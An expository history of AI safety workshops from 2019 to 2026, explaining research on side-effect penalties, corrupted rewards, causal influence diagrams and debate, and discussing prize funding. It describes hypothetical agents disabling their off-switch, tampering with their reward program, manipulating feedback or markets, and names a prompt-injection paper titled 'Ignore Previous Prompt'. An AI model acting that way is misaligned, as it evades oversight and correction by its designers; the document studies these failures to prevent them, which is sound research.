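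The eight papers at AISafety 2024 covered self-driving cars, privacy, noisy training data, the detection of AI-written text and similar subjects. The missing alignment papers are less striking than they look. If 7% of papers were on alignment, as at SafeAI the year before, a programme of eight would have none more than half the time:

0.93^8 ≈ 0.56

If the share had still been 27%, the chance would have been only about 8%. The 2024 programme is therefore consistent with a decline that had already happened by 2022, but it provides little evidence of whether the share fell further. Even the evidence for the earlier decline comes from only a handful of papers. The comparison is also between two different workshop series, and AISafety's first meeting, in August 2019, included several reinforcement learning papers relevant to alignment.

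Alignment authors had stopped coming, which probably explains the lack of alignment papers better than rejections do. Reviewers at AISafety 2024 rejected three papers, so alignment authors can have submitted three at most. The organisers were still interested, at least officially. Their 2024 call for papers listed corrigibility, reward hacking, oversight and the safety of AGI in nearly the same words as in 2019, and added a question about how to safeguard large language models. By then, alignment authors had other places to go, including the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety that NeurIPS accepted in 2022, where more of the audience worked on the kind of system that alignment researchers had begun to study.

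Counting papers by subject also misses some alignment researchers who evidently found SafeAI a useful place for work that wasn't about alignment. Joar Skalse, who later led the NeurIPS paper that formally defined reward hacking, presented work at SafeAI 2021 with Gavin Leech and Nandi Schoots on the safety of inductive logic programming, a method in which programs learn explicit rules from examples. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a former organiser of the reliability workshops, co-wrote a SafeAI 2023 paper on attacks against reinforcement learning agents.

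Invited speakers continued to address long-term safety for a little longer than the submitted papers did. At SafeAI 2023, Russell, Nitzberg and the Beijing researcher Song-Chun Zhu held a panel on AGI and alignment, and Vincent Conitzer spoke on cooperative AI. The ethics workshop of 2016 and Aligned AI in 2017 had shown the same pattern. By AISafety 2024, the keynotes too were on other subjects, including the certification of AI in aviation and Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for industry.

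### Mergers and disappearance

In August 2023, AISafety shared a two-day programme in Macao with SafeRL, a workshop on safe reinforcement learning. According to SafeRL's *AI Safety* page, the workshops shared only the programme and kept separate committees, deadlines and standards for accepting papers. SafeRL's authors gained the option of publishing through CEUR-WS. For AISafety's last known meeting, in 2024, the organisers announced a special focus on reinforcement learning, but none of the eight accepted papers has the term in its title.

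SafeAI seems to have ended with the 2023 meeting in Washington, which is the latest edition on its website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. AISafety is on IJCAI's list of workshops for 2024 but not for 2025, and there is no clear sign that it came back in 2026. It had 11 submissions in its last known year, so the organisers may have concluded that too few people wanted it.

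Narrower workshops have since covered parts of the subject. AAAI's 2025 programme included one on datasets and evaluators of AI safety, according to AAAI's magazine. In August 2026 the joint IJCAI and ECAI conference in Bremen held a half-day workshop on the safety of AI-generated content, then in its second year. IJCAI also announced its first workshop on "Safe Physical AI", for robots and other machines that work around people. The robotics workshop would suit the engineers who had filled most of SafeAI's programme, but a paper like the one on self-modification would need another venue.

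## August 2019 and after: what became of the papers from one AISafety session

The first AISafety workshop met in Macao on 11 and 12 August 2019, and one of its four sessions was entirely alignment papers. dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) lists four of the workshop's 20 papers under "Reinforcement Learning Safety". Two were about agents that damage things their reward function doesn't account for. The other two presented a way to diagram an agent's incentives and a method for detecting false rewards.

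Four papers are too few to give a success rate, but a complete session includes any that led to nothing. The sample is still favourable, because two of the four papers came entirely from DeepMind, and Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg co-authored both.

### Penalising what the reward leaves out

In a June 2018 blog post, Krakovna defined a side effect as a disruption that the agent doesn't need to cause to achieve its objective. A robot rewarded for moving boxes may break a vase in its path, because going around takes longer and the reward doesn't account for vases. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also have to anticipate everything else in the building that the robot could damage.

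A general penalty on changing the environment might spare designers from having to list every change an AI system should avoid. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the basic reason to expect this to work: people have already arranged the world more or less to their liking, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

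task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. β should be small enough that the omelette is still worth making, but large enough that the agent won't break a vase to save a few steps.

Their measure d is relative reachability. R(x; y) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, and the penalty is the average loss over all states s:

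d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Take an invented robot that can stand on either of two squares, in a room with one vase. The vase is whole or broken, so there are four possible states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four, since it could always break the vase later. Afterwards it can reach only two. Counting a reachable state as 1 and an unreachable one as 0, breaking the vase costs:

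(0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5

Suppose the robot earns 1 for crossing the room, loses 0.1 if it goes round the vase, and the penalty applies once. With no penalty, the robot goes straight through the vase because that route is worth 1 and the detour only 0.9. With β at 1, the straight route is worth 0.5, so the robot takes the detour. With β below 0.2, the straight route would be worth more than 0.9, so the robot would break the vase.

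Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was the same as for breaking one. Relative reachability improves on this, but in the invented room it makes little difference after the first few vases. Every broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The next 90 vases together add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help, but someone would have to supply the weights.

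### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the state when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent could not restore the starting state once the person had eaten the sushi, so it took the dish off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. It removes the reason to interfere, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can make the agent undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent put it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

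The stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna's team took from another paper in the session, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for a change only once, so it has no reason to reverse the change later. To catch delayed damage, such as putting a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it two steps later, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

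Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in both of these worlds, and in a third where an agent with no penalty pushed a box into a corner and could never get it out. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, an agent with no penalty already got 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so those two mainly tested whether the penalty would make matters worse. Only the box world showed the penalty improving the agent's behavior.

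The choice of β is a bigger weakness. For each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on a measure, hidden from the agent, of what the designer really wanted. A designer who could compute that measure would have little need for a penalty. The method also compares every pair of states, which the researchers concede is impractical in anything larger than a gridworld.

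### Keeping other goals within reach

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider designers who specify a reward, see what the agent does, correct the reward and try again. Correcting the reward is useless if the agent has already wrecked the factory it works in, so the agent should stay able to pursue the right goal even though nobody has told it what that goal is. They hoped that most goals depend on the same things. For instance, spilling paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor.

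Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli were at Oregon State University. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped run the reliability workshops, was at Berkeley. The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported the work.

Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the most it can expect to score on goal i if it takes action a in state s. The agent's reward becomes:

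R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

penalty = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

scale = sum over i of Q_i(s, do nothing)

The weight λ serves the same purpose as β. Suppose the invented robot has two auxiliary goals, watering the flowers in the vase and polishing a table, and each route counts as a single action. If the robot does nothing, it can expect 10 on each goal. If it walks through the vase, it can expect 0 for the flowers and 9 for the table, which is now a little further away. If it goes round the vase, it can expect 9 on each.

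straight through: (10 + 1) / 20 = 0.55

going round: (1 + 1) / 20 = 0.1

With λ at 1, the straight route scores 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 and the detour scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the robot takes the detour. AUP also slightly penalizes the harmless detour, which relative reachability did not do in the earlier calculation.

In this example one of the goals happens to involve the vase. Turner and colleagues chose their goals at random, normally 30 at a time, and found that five were enough to prevent the damage in their test. This result, the paper's most surprising, supports their guess that goals overlap, at least in small worlds where the agent can ruin only a few things.

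AUP also penalises any change in what the agent can achieve, including gains. Penalising gains matters when the agent faces an off-switch. Shutdown would leave it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. If only losses were penalised, the agent could disable the switch without penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the agents in five gridworlds, each with one behavior to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet that was already moving. To pass, an agent had to avoid that behavior. It also had to finish its task, except in the off-switch world, where it could not reach the goal without disabling the switch.

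| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability, 2018 version | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

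AUP outperforms relative reachability mostly because of its baseline and because it counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it adopted both features. The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learnt without a model failed the off-switch test, because disabling the switch made little difference to what it could achieve in the next step.

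### From Macao to NeurIPS

The two teams knew each other's work before the workshop's reviewers saw it. The submission deadline was 18 May 2019, according to EasyChair. Krakovna's team had released the first version of their paper in June 2018. Turner's team released theirs in February 2019 and thanked Krakovna for her feedback. In slides for a talk that month, Krakovna (2019) listed a 2018 piece by Turner on the same method.

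Part of the exchange took place on forums. *Worrying about the Vase*, a forum post about a different remedy for side effects, quotes Krakovna on the agent that rescues a vase and then breaks it. Another post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, links to a DeepMind article that presents relative reachability and AUP together. The most useful traceable change was Krakovna's adoption of the stepwise baseline, which came from Turner's team, not from a reviewer.

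"Conservative Agency" is the clearest case of a paper from the session later reaching a higher venue. It appeared at AIES in 2020 as "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation", with the same three authors. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reprints the AIES version, whose abstract repeats whole sentences from the workshop version. AIES was a step up from a workshop, but not the main track of one of the five large AI conferences.

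Both ideas appeared in new papers at NeurIPS 2020. Turner, Tadepalli and Neale Ratzlaff, who is thanked in the workshop paper for help with its preparation, extended AUP to more complex environments. Krakovna and three of her co-authors, joined by Richard Ngo, published "Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks", whose method rewards an agent for staying able to do other tasks later. Turner's paper directly extends the workshop paper. Krakovna's is harder to classify because it keeps the aim and much of the mathematics but replaces the penalty with a reward.

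### The case against impact penalties

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021), presented at SafeAI in February 2021, is the most thorough criticism of both methods. It treats relative reachability and AUP as variants of one formula and goes through that formula's parts. Sandhya Saisubramanian also gave an invited talk on side effects at the workshop, according to Espinoza and colleagues.

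Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a motorway, since it leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had seen this problem themselves. On a winding road, a car that did nothing would soon crash, so an agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

Lindner and colleagues also defend some kinds of offsetting, using an example from Krakovna's NeurIPS paper. A robot on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it.

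Krakovna's team had proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it would have no incentive to undo the task itself. Lindner and colleagues doubt this would work, for three reasons. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough to make the agent ignore damage. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing has an incentive to avoid being shut down, which is the problem described in "Corrigibility".

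Small actions can also have large and unpredictable effects. If the agent's movements change next month's weather, almost anything it does will take the world far from the baseline. The agent will then do nothing if λ is high, and if λ is low it may treat causing a hurricane no differently from causing a shower. The problem is worse for more capable agents because they can foresee more of the differences from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that chance disturbances average out. They knew of no one who had built such a penalty.

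They also object that the size of an impact is a bad guide to its harm. In their example, an AI that runs a chemical plant is penalized by the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. The example is slightly unfair to the two workshop papers, neither of which measures impact by mass. AUP would penalize a toxic spill because the spill would frustrate many goals, but it would also penalize an unexpected benefit, such as a cheap way of removing carbon dioxide from the air.

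Designers could choose auxiliary goals that separate good effects from bad ones, but they would then have to specify what people value, which the penalty was meant to avoid. A broader doubt, common on the forums, is that it's hard to design a penalty that doesn't depend on human values, prevents catastrophes and still leaves the agent useful.

The two sides disagree most clearly about λ. Turner and colleagues thought a designer could start with a high value and lower it until the agent did something useful. Lindner and colleagues replied that the range of useful values might be so narrow that the designer would skip past it.

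The invented vase example shows how this could happen. If the detour costs 0.1, the robot goes around the vase for any λ between about 0.22 and 9. If the detour costs 0.8, it does so only for λ between about 1.8 and 2. In that second case, a designer who started at 5 and kept halving λ would see the robot stay put at 5 and 2.5, then break the vase at 1.25.

Krakovna discussed her two papers and the open problems on the podcast AXRP three months after the workshop, though apparently not in reply to this critique. Forum posters also kept cataloguing the difficulties. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* says that its writers changed their minds while writing it and expect to be partly wrong.

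*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a partial answer to the objection about λ. It builds on AUP but adjusts λ while the system is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that can keep an error rate near a chosen level. This gives a guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The guarantee would be valuable for frequent, minor damage but is less reassuring for damage that can't be undone, since a low long-run rate still allows the occasional bad outcome. The method also replaces AUP's Q-values with scores of any kind, which might let it work outside the gridworlds.

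### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Lindner and colleagues suggest telling good offsetting from bad by tracing which events are consequences of the task itself. For tasks without a clear goal, they propose using causal influence diagrams, which another paper in the Macao session had applied to AI safety. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) redrew the main proposals for safe advanced AI in this one notation. Several of those proposals came from people who published on forums and blogs, including Paul Christiano and Stuart Armstrong. The 2019 paper contains no experiments.

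A reader can find an incentive in three steps:

1. Draw a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a further node for everything else that matters.
2. Draw an arrow wherever one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows that fact when it decides.
3. Look for a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The agent may have a reason to influence anything along the path.

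A system rewarded for predicting share prices correctly can influence those prices if traders act on its predictions. In a diagram of this setup, one arrow runs from the prediction to the price and another from the price to the reward. The system could therefore earn the full reward by predicting that a company's shares will be worthless and frightening investors into bankrupting the company. To prevent this, Armstrong proposed rewarding the system according to what would have happened if nobody had read the prediction. The new diagram has no path from the prediction through the real price to the reward.

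Reward tampering can be shown in the same way. If an agent can alter the program that computes its rewards, a path runs from its action through that program to its later rewards. Everitt and colleagues favour having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, which removes the arrow from the altered program to the reward. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, a poster by Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) at the same workshop, classifies such tampering.

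The diagrams are most useful for comparing proposals that sound alike. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell had presented at NIPS in 2016, the reward depends directly on what the person wants. In reward modelling, a model learns from the person's feedback and supplies the reward. The diagram for reward modelling therefore has a path from the agent's actions through the feedback to its later rewards, which raises the question of whether the agent could gain by influencing that feedback.

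A path shows only that an agent might benefit from exerting influence, because the diagram leaves out the numbers. The method also assumes that the agent is competent and knows its situation. Everitt and colleagues accept that it reveals little about agents with limited rationality or systems that adversarial inputs can fool. If people trusted a diagram with a missing arrow, they would be worse off than with no diagram.

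Other researchers soon took up the project. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an attempt, begun in the second half of 2019, to diagram the indifference methods from "Corrigibility" and later work. This proved much harder than expected, because the existing diagrams showed the methods in action but not what made them work. Everitt continued in the same direction with new co-authors. The bibliography of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) includes a paper on causality in games by Everitt, Ryan Carey and four others, which appears in AAAI's 2024 proceedings as a reprinted abstract. That paper is new work on the same kind of diagram, not a later version of the workshop paper.

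### False rewards and AI Safety Camp

The last of the four papers addresses a problem from the main track of IJCAI 2017, where Everitt, Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Legg had described agents that see a corrupted reward, which differs from the true one in some states. They proved that such an agent can't learn the right behaviour in general, but that a quantilizer can under strong assumptions.

Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, looked for another set of assumptions. They suppose that the true reward changes gradually from one state to the next, while corruption produces sudden spikes. Given a distance between states, two rewards conflict if they differ by more than that distance:

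|C(x) − C(y)| > distance(x, y)

Here C is the reward the agent sees. The algorithm ranks states by how badly each conflicts with the others. It works down the list, marking states as corrupt, until it reaches one that doesn't conflict with any unmarked state. It then gives each corrupt state the lowest reward consistent with the trusted states around it.

Their first test was a grid of 25 squares, with true rewards rising from 6 at the start to 10 at the goal. Two corners displayed a reward of 11 but were worth 6. Each of these corners conflicted with eight other squares, while no square showing its true reward conflicted with more than two, so the corners ranked first. One corner's nearest trusted neighbour was one step away and had a reward of 7, so the corner's lowest possible reward was 7 − 1 = 6, its true value.

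A standard learning agent headed for a corner with false rewards and appeared to earn 73, but its true total was 48. With the algorithm, the agent earned 64, the same as an agent that could see the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes rather than 31,410. In a harder grid, where the best route passed through squares with false rewards, it again earned 64 and took about twice as long as the agent that could see the true rewards.

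The method needs the right distance measure, and supplying one amounts to knowing in advance how fast the true reward can change. It would also miss errors that build up gradually, such as a reward function that slightly overvalues a whole region, because they produce no spikes. Many mistakes in specifying a goal may be of this kind.

Jason Mancuso and Alok Singh listed companies as their affiliations, Tomasz Kisielewski was independent and David Lindner was at ETH Zürich. None of the four authors listed DeepMind or Berkeley. They did a significant part of the work at the second AI Safety Camp, where new collaborators agree on a research proposal, prepare online as a team and then try out the proposal in intensive sprints, according to *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*.

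They also had expert advice that most newcomers lack. They thank Krakovna and Everitt for feedback on the work, and Rohin Shah, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving for comments on early proposals. Those five probably knew the problem better than most of the workshop's reviewers did.

It is unclear whether the paper had a main-track successor, but Lindner later wrote the critique of impact penalties for SafeAI. Tomáš Gavenčiak, who co-wrote the paper on self-modifying agents at the same SafeAI meeting, had also attended the second camp, where his team worked on value learning in games. The camp reached its tenth edition in 2025. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists published papers, grants and moves into full-time safety work among the camp's results.

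## 2022: the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS and its prizes for discussing existential risk

The ML Safety Workshop met online on 9 December 2022 as part of NeurIPS, and its organisers offered prizes to authors who discussed existential risk by name. They announced that, to their knowledge, it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss such risks. Organisers of the earlier workshops had usually placed alignment under a broader heading, such as ethics, reliability or long-term safety.

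### The organisers and their four areas

NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists Dan Hendrycks first, followed by Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini. In *ML Safety*, a talk notice, Hendrycks introduces himself as director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, and as a recent Berkeley graduate advised by Song and Steinhardt. Krakovna, of DeepMind, had helped organise SafeML in 2019, and Carlini, of Google, had reviewed for it. Steinhardt was a doctoral student when he sent the calls for the 2016 reliability workshops.

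Three of the five had also written the roadmap that the workshop followed. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divide the subject into four areas:

- Robustness means building systems that withstand adversaries and highly unusual situations.
- Monitoring means detecting anomalies, malicious use and abilities that nobody meant a model to have.
- Alignment means building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
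- Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider risks in how people handle AI, for example by defending against cyberattacks or helping officials make better decisions.

In their announcement, the organisers connected these areas with advanced AI. They wrote that interpretability might reveal an advanced system's goals and that alignment included making agents corrigible. The summary on the NeurIPS site leaves this out, and mentions "long-term and long-tail safety risks" but not existential risk. The conference pages for the 2016 and 2017 reliability workshops had also left out value learning and reward hacking.

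### What the workshop accepted

The programme lists 133 posters, nearly four times as many papers as SafeML accepted. It doesn't include the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reports accepting 34 of 51 papers (67%) for a smaller NeurIPS workshop on AI agents two years later. At that rate, 133 acceptances would imply about 200 submissions, but the 2022 committee may have been stricter or more lenient.

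About 20 of the posters (15%) were on alignment, by a generous reading of their titles, compared with 14% at SafeML. Roughly 40 titles contain some form of "adversarial" or "attack", and none mentions existential risk. The prizes evidently didn't change the mix of subjects much, though the workshop had more alignment papers than any of the earlier ones.

Some of them were forum-style papers. Paul de Font-Reaulx argued that alignment researchers should pay more attention to systems that keep learning and have changing goals, because the most capable systems will probably be like this, according to *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety* (2022), a round-up published on the day of the workshop. Betty Hou and Brian Green proposed separating the alignment of AI with individuals from its alignment with organisations and with nations.

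Steinhardt and Carlini each co-wrote a poster for the workshop they were organising, which NeurIPS would now forbid. David Krueger, one of the six invited speakers, co-wrote five posters. All 133 posters shared two 45-minute sessions, so a visitor who gave each poster five minutes could have seen 18. An unknown author hoping to meet established academics would have had a better chance in person than in a crowded online session.

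### Was it the first?

The organisers' claim is true only if "top ML conference" excludes general AI conferences such as AAAI, which may be why they used that phrase. At AAAI that February, SafeAI (2022), part of a workshop series that CSER had helped to start, again promised to look at long-term as well as short-term safety.

Aligned AI at NIPS in 2017 and SafeML at ICLR in 2019 are stronger precedents, since both were held at leading machine learning conferences and covered the control of much more capable systems. Krakovna had worked on SafeML, so at least one organiser of the 2022 workshop knew this history. These conferences had therefore already covered long-term safety, and the 2022 workshop added the explicit name and the prize for writing about it.

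### What the prizes paid for

The prizes totalled $100,000, half for the best papers and half for analyses of existential risk. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave the awards and lists the workshop among its projects on its *Field Building* page. To qualify for an analysis prize, authors had to explain adequately how their work related to existential risk from AI and engage with existing arguments for the risk or strategies for reducing it. The winning analyses appeared in an appendix.

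The ML Safety Newsletter described the same prize as one for discussing "catastrophic or existential risks". That wording suited authors who took large disasters seriously but doubted that AI would cause extinction. The newsletter gave the submission deadline as 30 September.

That June, Hendrycks had co-written a guide to this kind of analysis, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). He and his co-author complain that although much safety research aims to reduce existential risk, the literature has no grounded discussion of it. They accept that many people think the risk is low, citing some single-digit percentage estimates for the next century, but still see substantial value in working out the dangers ahead of time.

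How much work this took depended on the paper. Someone writing about side effects could begin with the argument that a capable agent will damage whatever its reward leaves out, and say which step of that argument the method blocks. They then had to explain why a method tested on a small grid might work on a far more capable system. Someone writing about fooling image classifiers needed a longer argument. They could, for example, use Ian Goodfellow's point from 2017 that an AI system may learn to fool the model that supplies its rewards.

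A poster by Marius Hobbhahn, Tom Lieberum and David Seiler shows how an ordinary experiment could lead to a discussion of existential risk. They asked language models which of two events caused the other, as in "My car got dirty. I washed the car." Larger models did better, as did models given more worked examples first. All did worse when the form of the question suggested one answer and its content another, so they were not relying on content alone. The poster ends with the implications for AI safety.

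### Paying people to discuss a motive

One advantage of the prize was that entering took little extra work. A researcher with a finished paper needed no new experiments, but did have to read arguments that many people in machine learning knew only from headlines. Entrants also had to put their reasons in writing, which made those reasons easier to criticise. If someone studies robustness because they fear human extinction, others can't check whether the research would help until that person explains the connection.

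Critics can also point out that an author who needs no new experiments does no new research. The $50,000 on offer gave someone who had spent a year on adversarial stickers a reason to conclude that the work mattered to humanity's survival, since an author who looked hard for a connection and found none had little to submit. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, handled this better in a contest advertised in the same newsletter. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work relevant to its own assumptions about AI, and said it wanted outsiders to scrutinise them.

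CAIS's own analysis supports part of the objection. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes a model, built for CAIS, that measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness by an average research scientist, and work on topics that CAIS considers more relevant counts for more. The model's developers did not expect authors to do significantly more relevant research while preparing their workshop papers. They expected the benefit to come later, from a small shift in what people chose to study, and thought it "plausible" that the risk analyses had helped cause such a shift.

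| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The workshop with $75,000 less in prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| A prize for research on making AI averse to power | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| A safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| A talented scientist's work for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The first two rows show that the first $35,000 yields 250 QARYs, while the extra $75,000 adds 110, or about 1,500 per $1 million. On CAIS's own figures, most of the prize money was therefore the least cost-effective part of the budget, though still far more cost-effective than funding a scientist. The figures don't separate the best-paper prizes from those for risk analyses.

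Comparison with a hypothetical prize for research on power aversion makes the workshop's prizes harder to defend. The hypothetical prize would pay for work on a chosen problem instead of discussion of existential risk as a motive, and its estimated value per dollar is three times as high.

These figures are guesses, as the developers acknowledged. They assessed each programme as if it had not yet happened, and asked people who had run such programmes what participants would study with and without the programme. They also counted one professor as ten research scientists, which favours any event that attracts professors. When a reader asked how they had arrived at the figures, they agreed that the process was far from perfect and said they would want to survey participants before and after a programme in future.

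That survey would address the main disagreement, which is over whether explaining a motive changes what someone studies next. Without it, the prize is known to have produced a number of written arguments about existential risk, which was one of its aims, but the only support for the idea that it also led to different research is intuition.

### The best papers

At least two papers won best-paper awards. One was *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), on attacks on language models. Another was "All's Well That Ends Well", by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, all at Oxford. It was about side effects, as were two papers from the 2019 session in Macao. According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, the method penalises impact with "bespoke" measures of distance, which prevent side effects but still let the agent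 finish its task.

"Bespoke" moves away from the general penalties of the Macao papers, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), by having the designer tailor the measure of impact. The designer can treat a smashed vase as a big change and a used egg as a small one, which answers the complaint that the size of an impact is a bad guide to its harm. However, the designer has to anticipate side effects like the smashed vase to include them in the measure.

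Skalse's career shows why it is hard to credit a prize with keeping anyone in the field. He had already taken part in SafeAI and worked on the NeurIPS paper on reward hacking, so he would very probably have stayed without the award.

### A reason for the side-effect penalty

Three other posters had "side effects" in their titles. In one, Alexander Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli asked what problem a side-effect penalty is supposed to solve. Turner and Tadepalli had worked on attainable utility preservation (AUP), whose critics objected that nobody knew how to choose the penalty's weight, λ.

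According to its NeurIPS abstract, the poster models an agent that is unsure of its true objective and learns it only later. It includes a proof that the best such agent trades off its present, imperfect reward against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. Krakovna and her co-authors had proposed rewarding agents for that ability in 2020, and this result gives a reason to do so.

The robot and the vase show how this works. Going straight through the vase earns 1 and going round it earns 0.9. Suppose the designers will later ask the robot either to water the flowers in the vase or to polish a table, with equal probability, and that either job is worth 1 if the robot can still do it:

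straight through: 1 + (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.5

going round: 0.9 + (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.9

The robot goes around the vase, and would break it only if the chance of the flower job were below 10%. The designers don't have to pick λ by hand, because how cautious the robot is depends on what they may want later. But they do have to put a probability on each possible request, and that list would be very long for an agent acting in the real world. Turner and his co-authors tested the idea in two gridworlds.

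### Old forum arguments, now with proofs

Skalse and Abate's "Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" addresses part of the problem of inferring what people want from what they do when they are not fully rational, which Stuart Armstrong and Jessica Taylor had discussed on a forum in 2016.

Inferring someone's reward function requires a model of how their behaviour depends on it. One standard model, Boltzmann rationality, treats people as noisy choosers who pick better options more often:

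P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. A person with β = 1 choosing between options worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. A researcher who wrongly assumes β = 2 will infer a gap of 0.5 instead of 1, but will still get the order right. If the person instead picks the worse option 73% of the time out of habit, the researcher will get the order wrong with any positive β, and more data will make them more confident in the wrong order.

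Skalse and Abate worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of three standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. A designer can use their result to judge when to distrust an inference, but it doesn't supply the correct model of people that Armstrong wanted. The paper was in AAAI's main programme in February 2023, two months after the workshop. AAAI's reviewers must have been reading it at about the same time as the workshop's reviewers, if not earlier, so the workshop can have had little to do with its acceptance.

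The same pair also submitted "The Reward Hypothesis is False". The hypothesis is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. A small example shows how it can fail. An agent can choose project A, which scores 10 for A and 0 for B, or project B, which scores 0 for A and 10 for B. If it tosses a coin to choose, it scores 5 for each on average. Someone who wants the lower of the two average scores to be as high as possible will prefer the coin toss. But whatever rewards the designer attaches to A and B, the expected reward of the toss is halfway between them, so it can never be higher than both.

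Skalse and Abate prove similar results for risk-averse agents and for what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do. An example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. Much of the work on side effects has this form. For example, relative reachability also depends on where the agent could still go.

Forum readers also followed interpretability closely. Kevin Wang and four co-authors, including Steinhardt and Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were at home, and Tom passed the salt to", which it usually continues with "Anna". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. The paper appeared in ICLR's main track in 2023. ICLR's submission deadline had fallen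 two days before the workshop's, so again the authors had submitted to the main conference before the workshop made its decision.

One poster reported a negative result on debate, a proposal to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Alicia Parrish, Sam Bowman and colleagues gave people hard reading comprehension questions and found that two turns of argument did not help them answer. Longer exchanges or better debaters might still help, but supporters could no longer assume that debate helps the judge.

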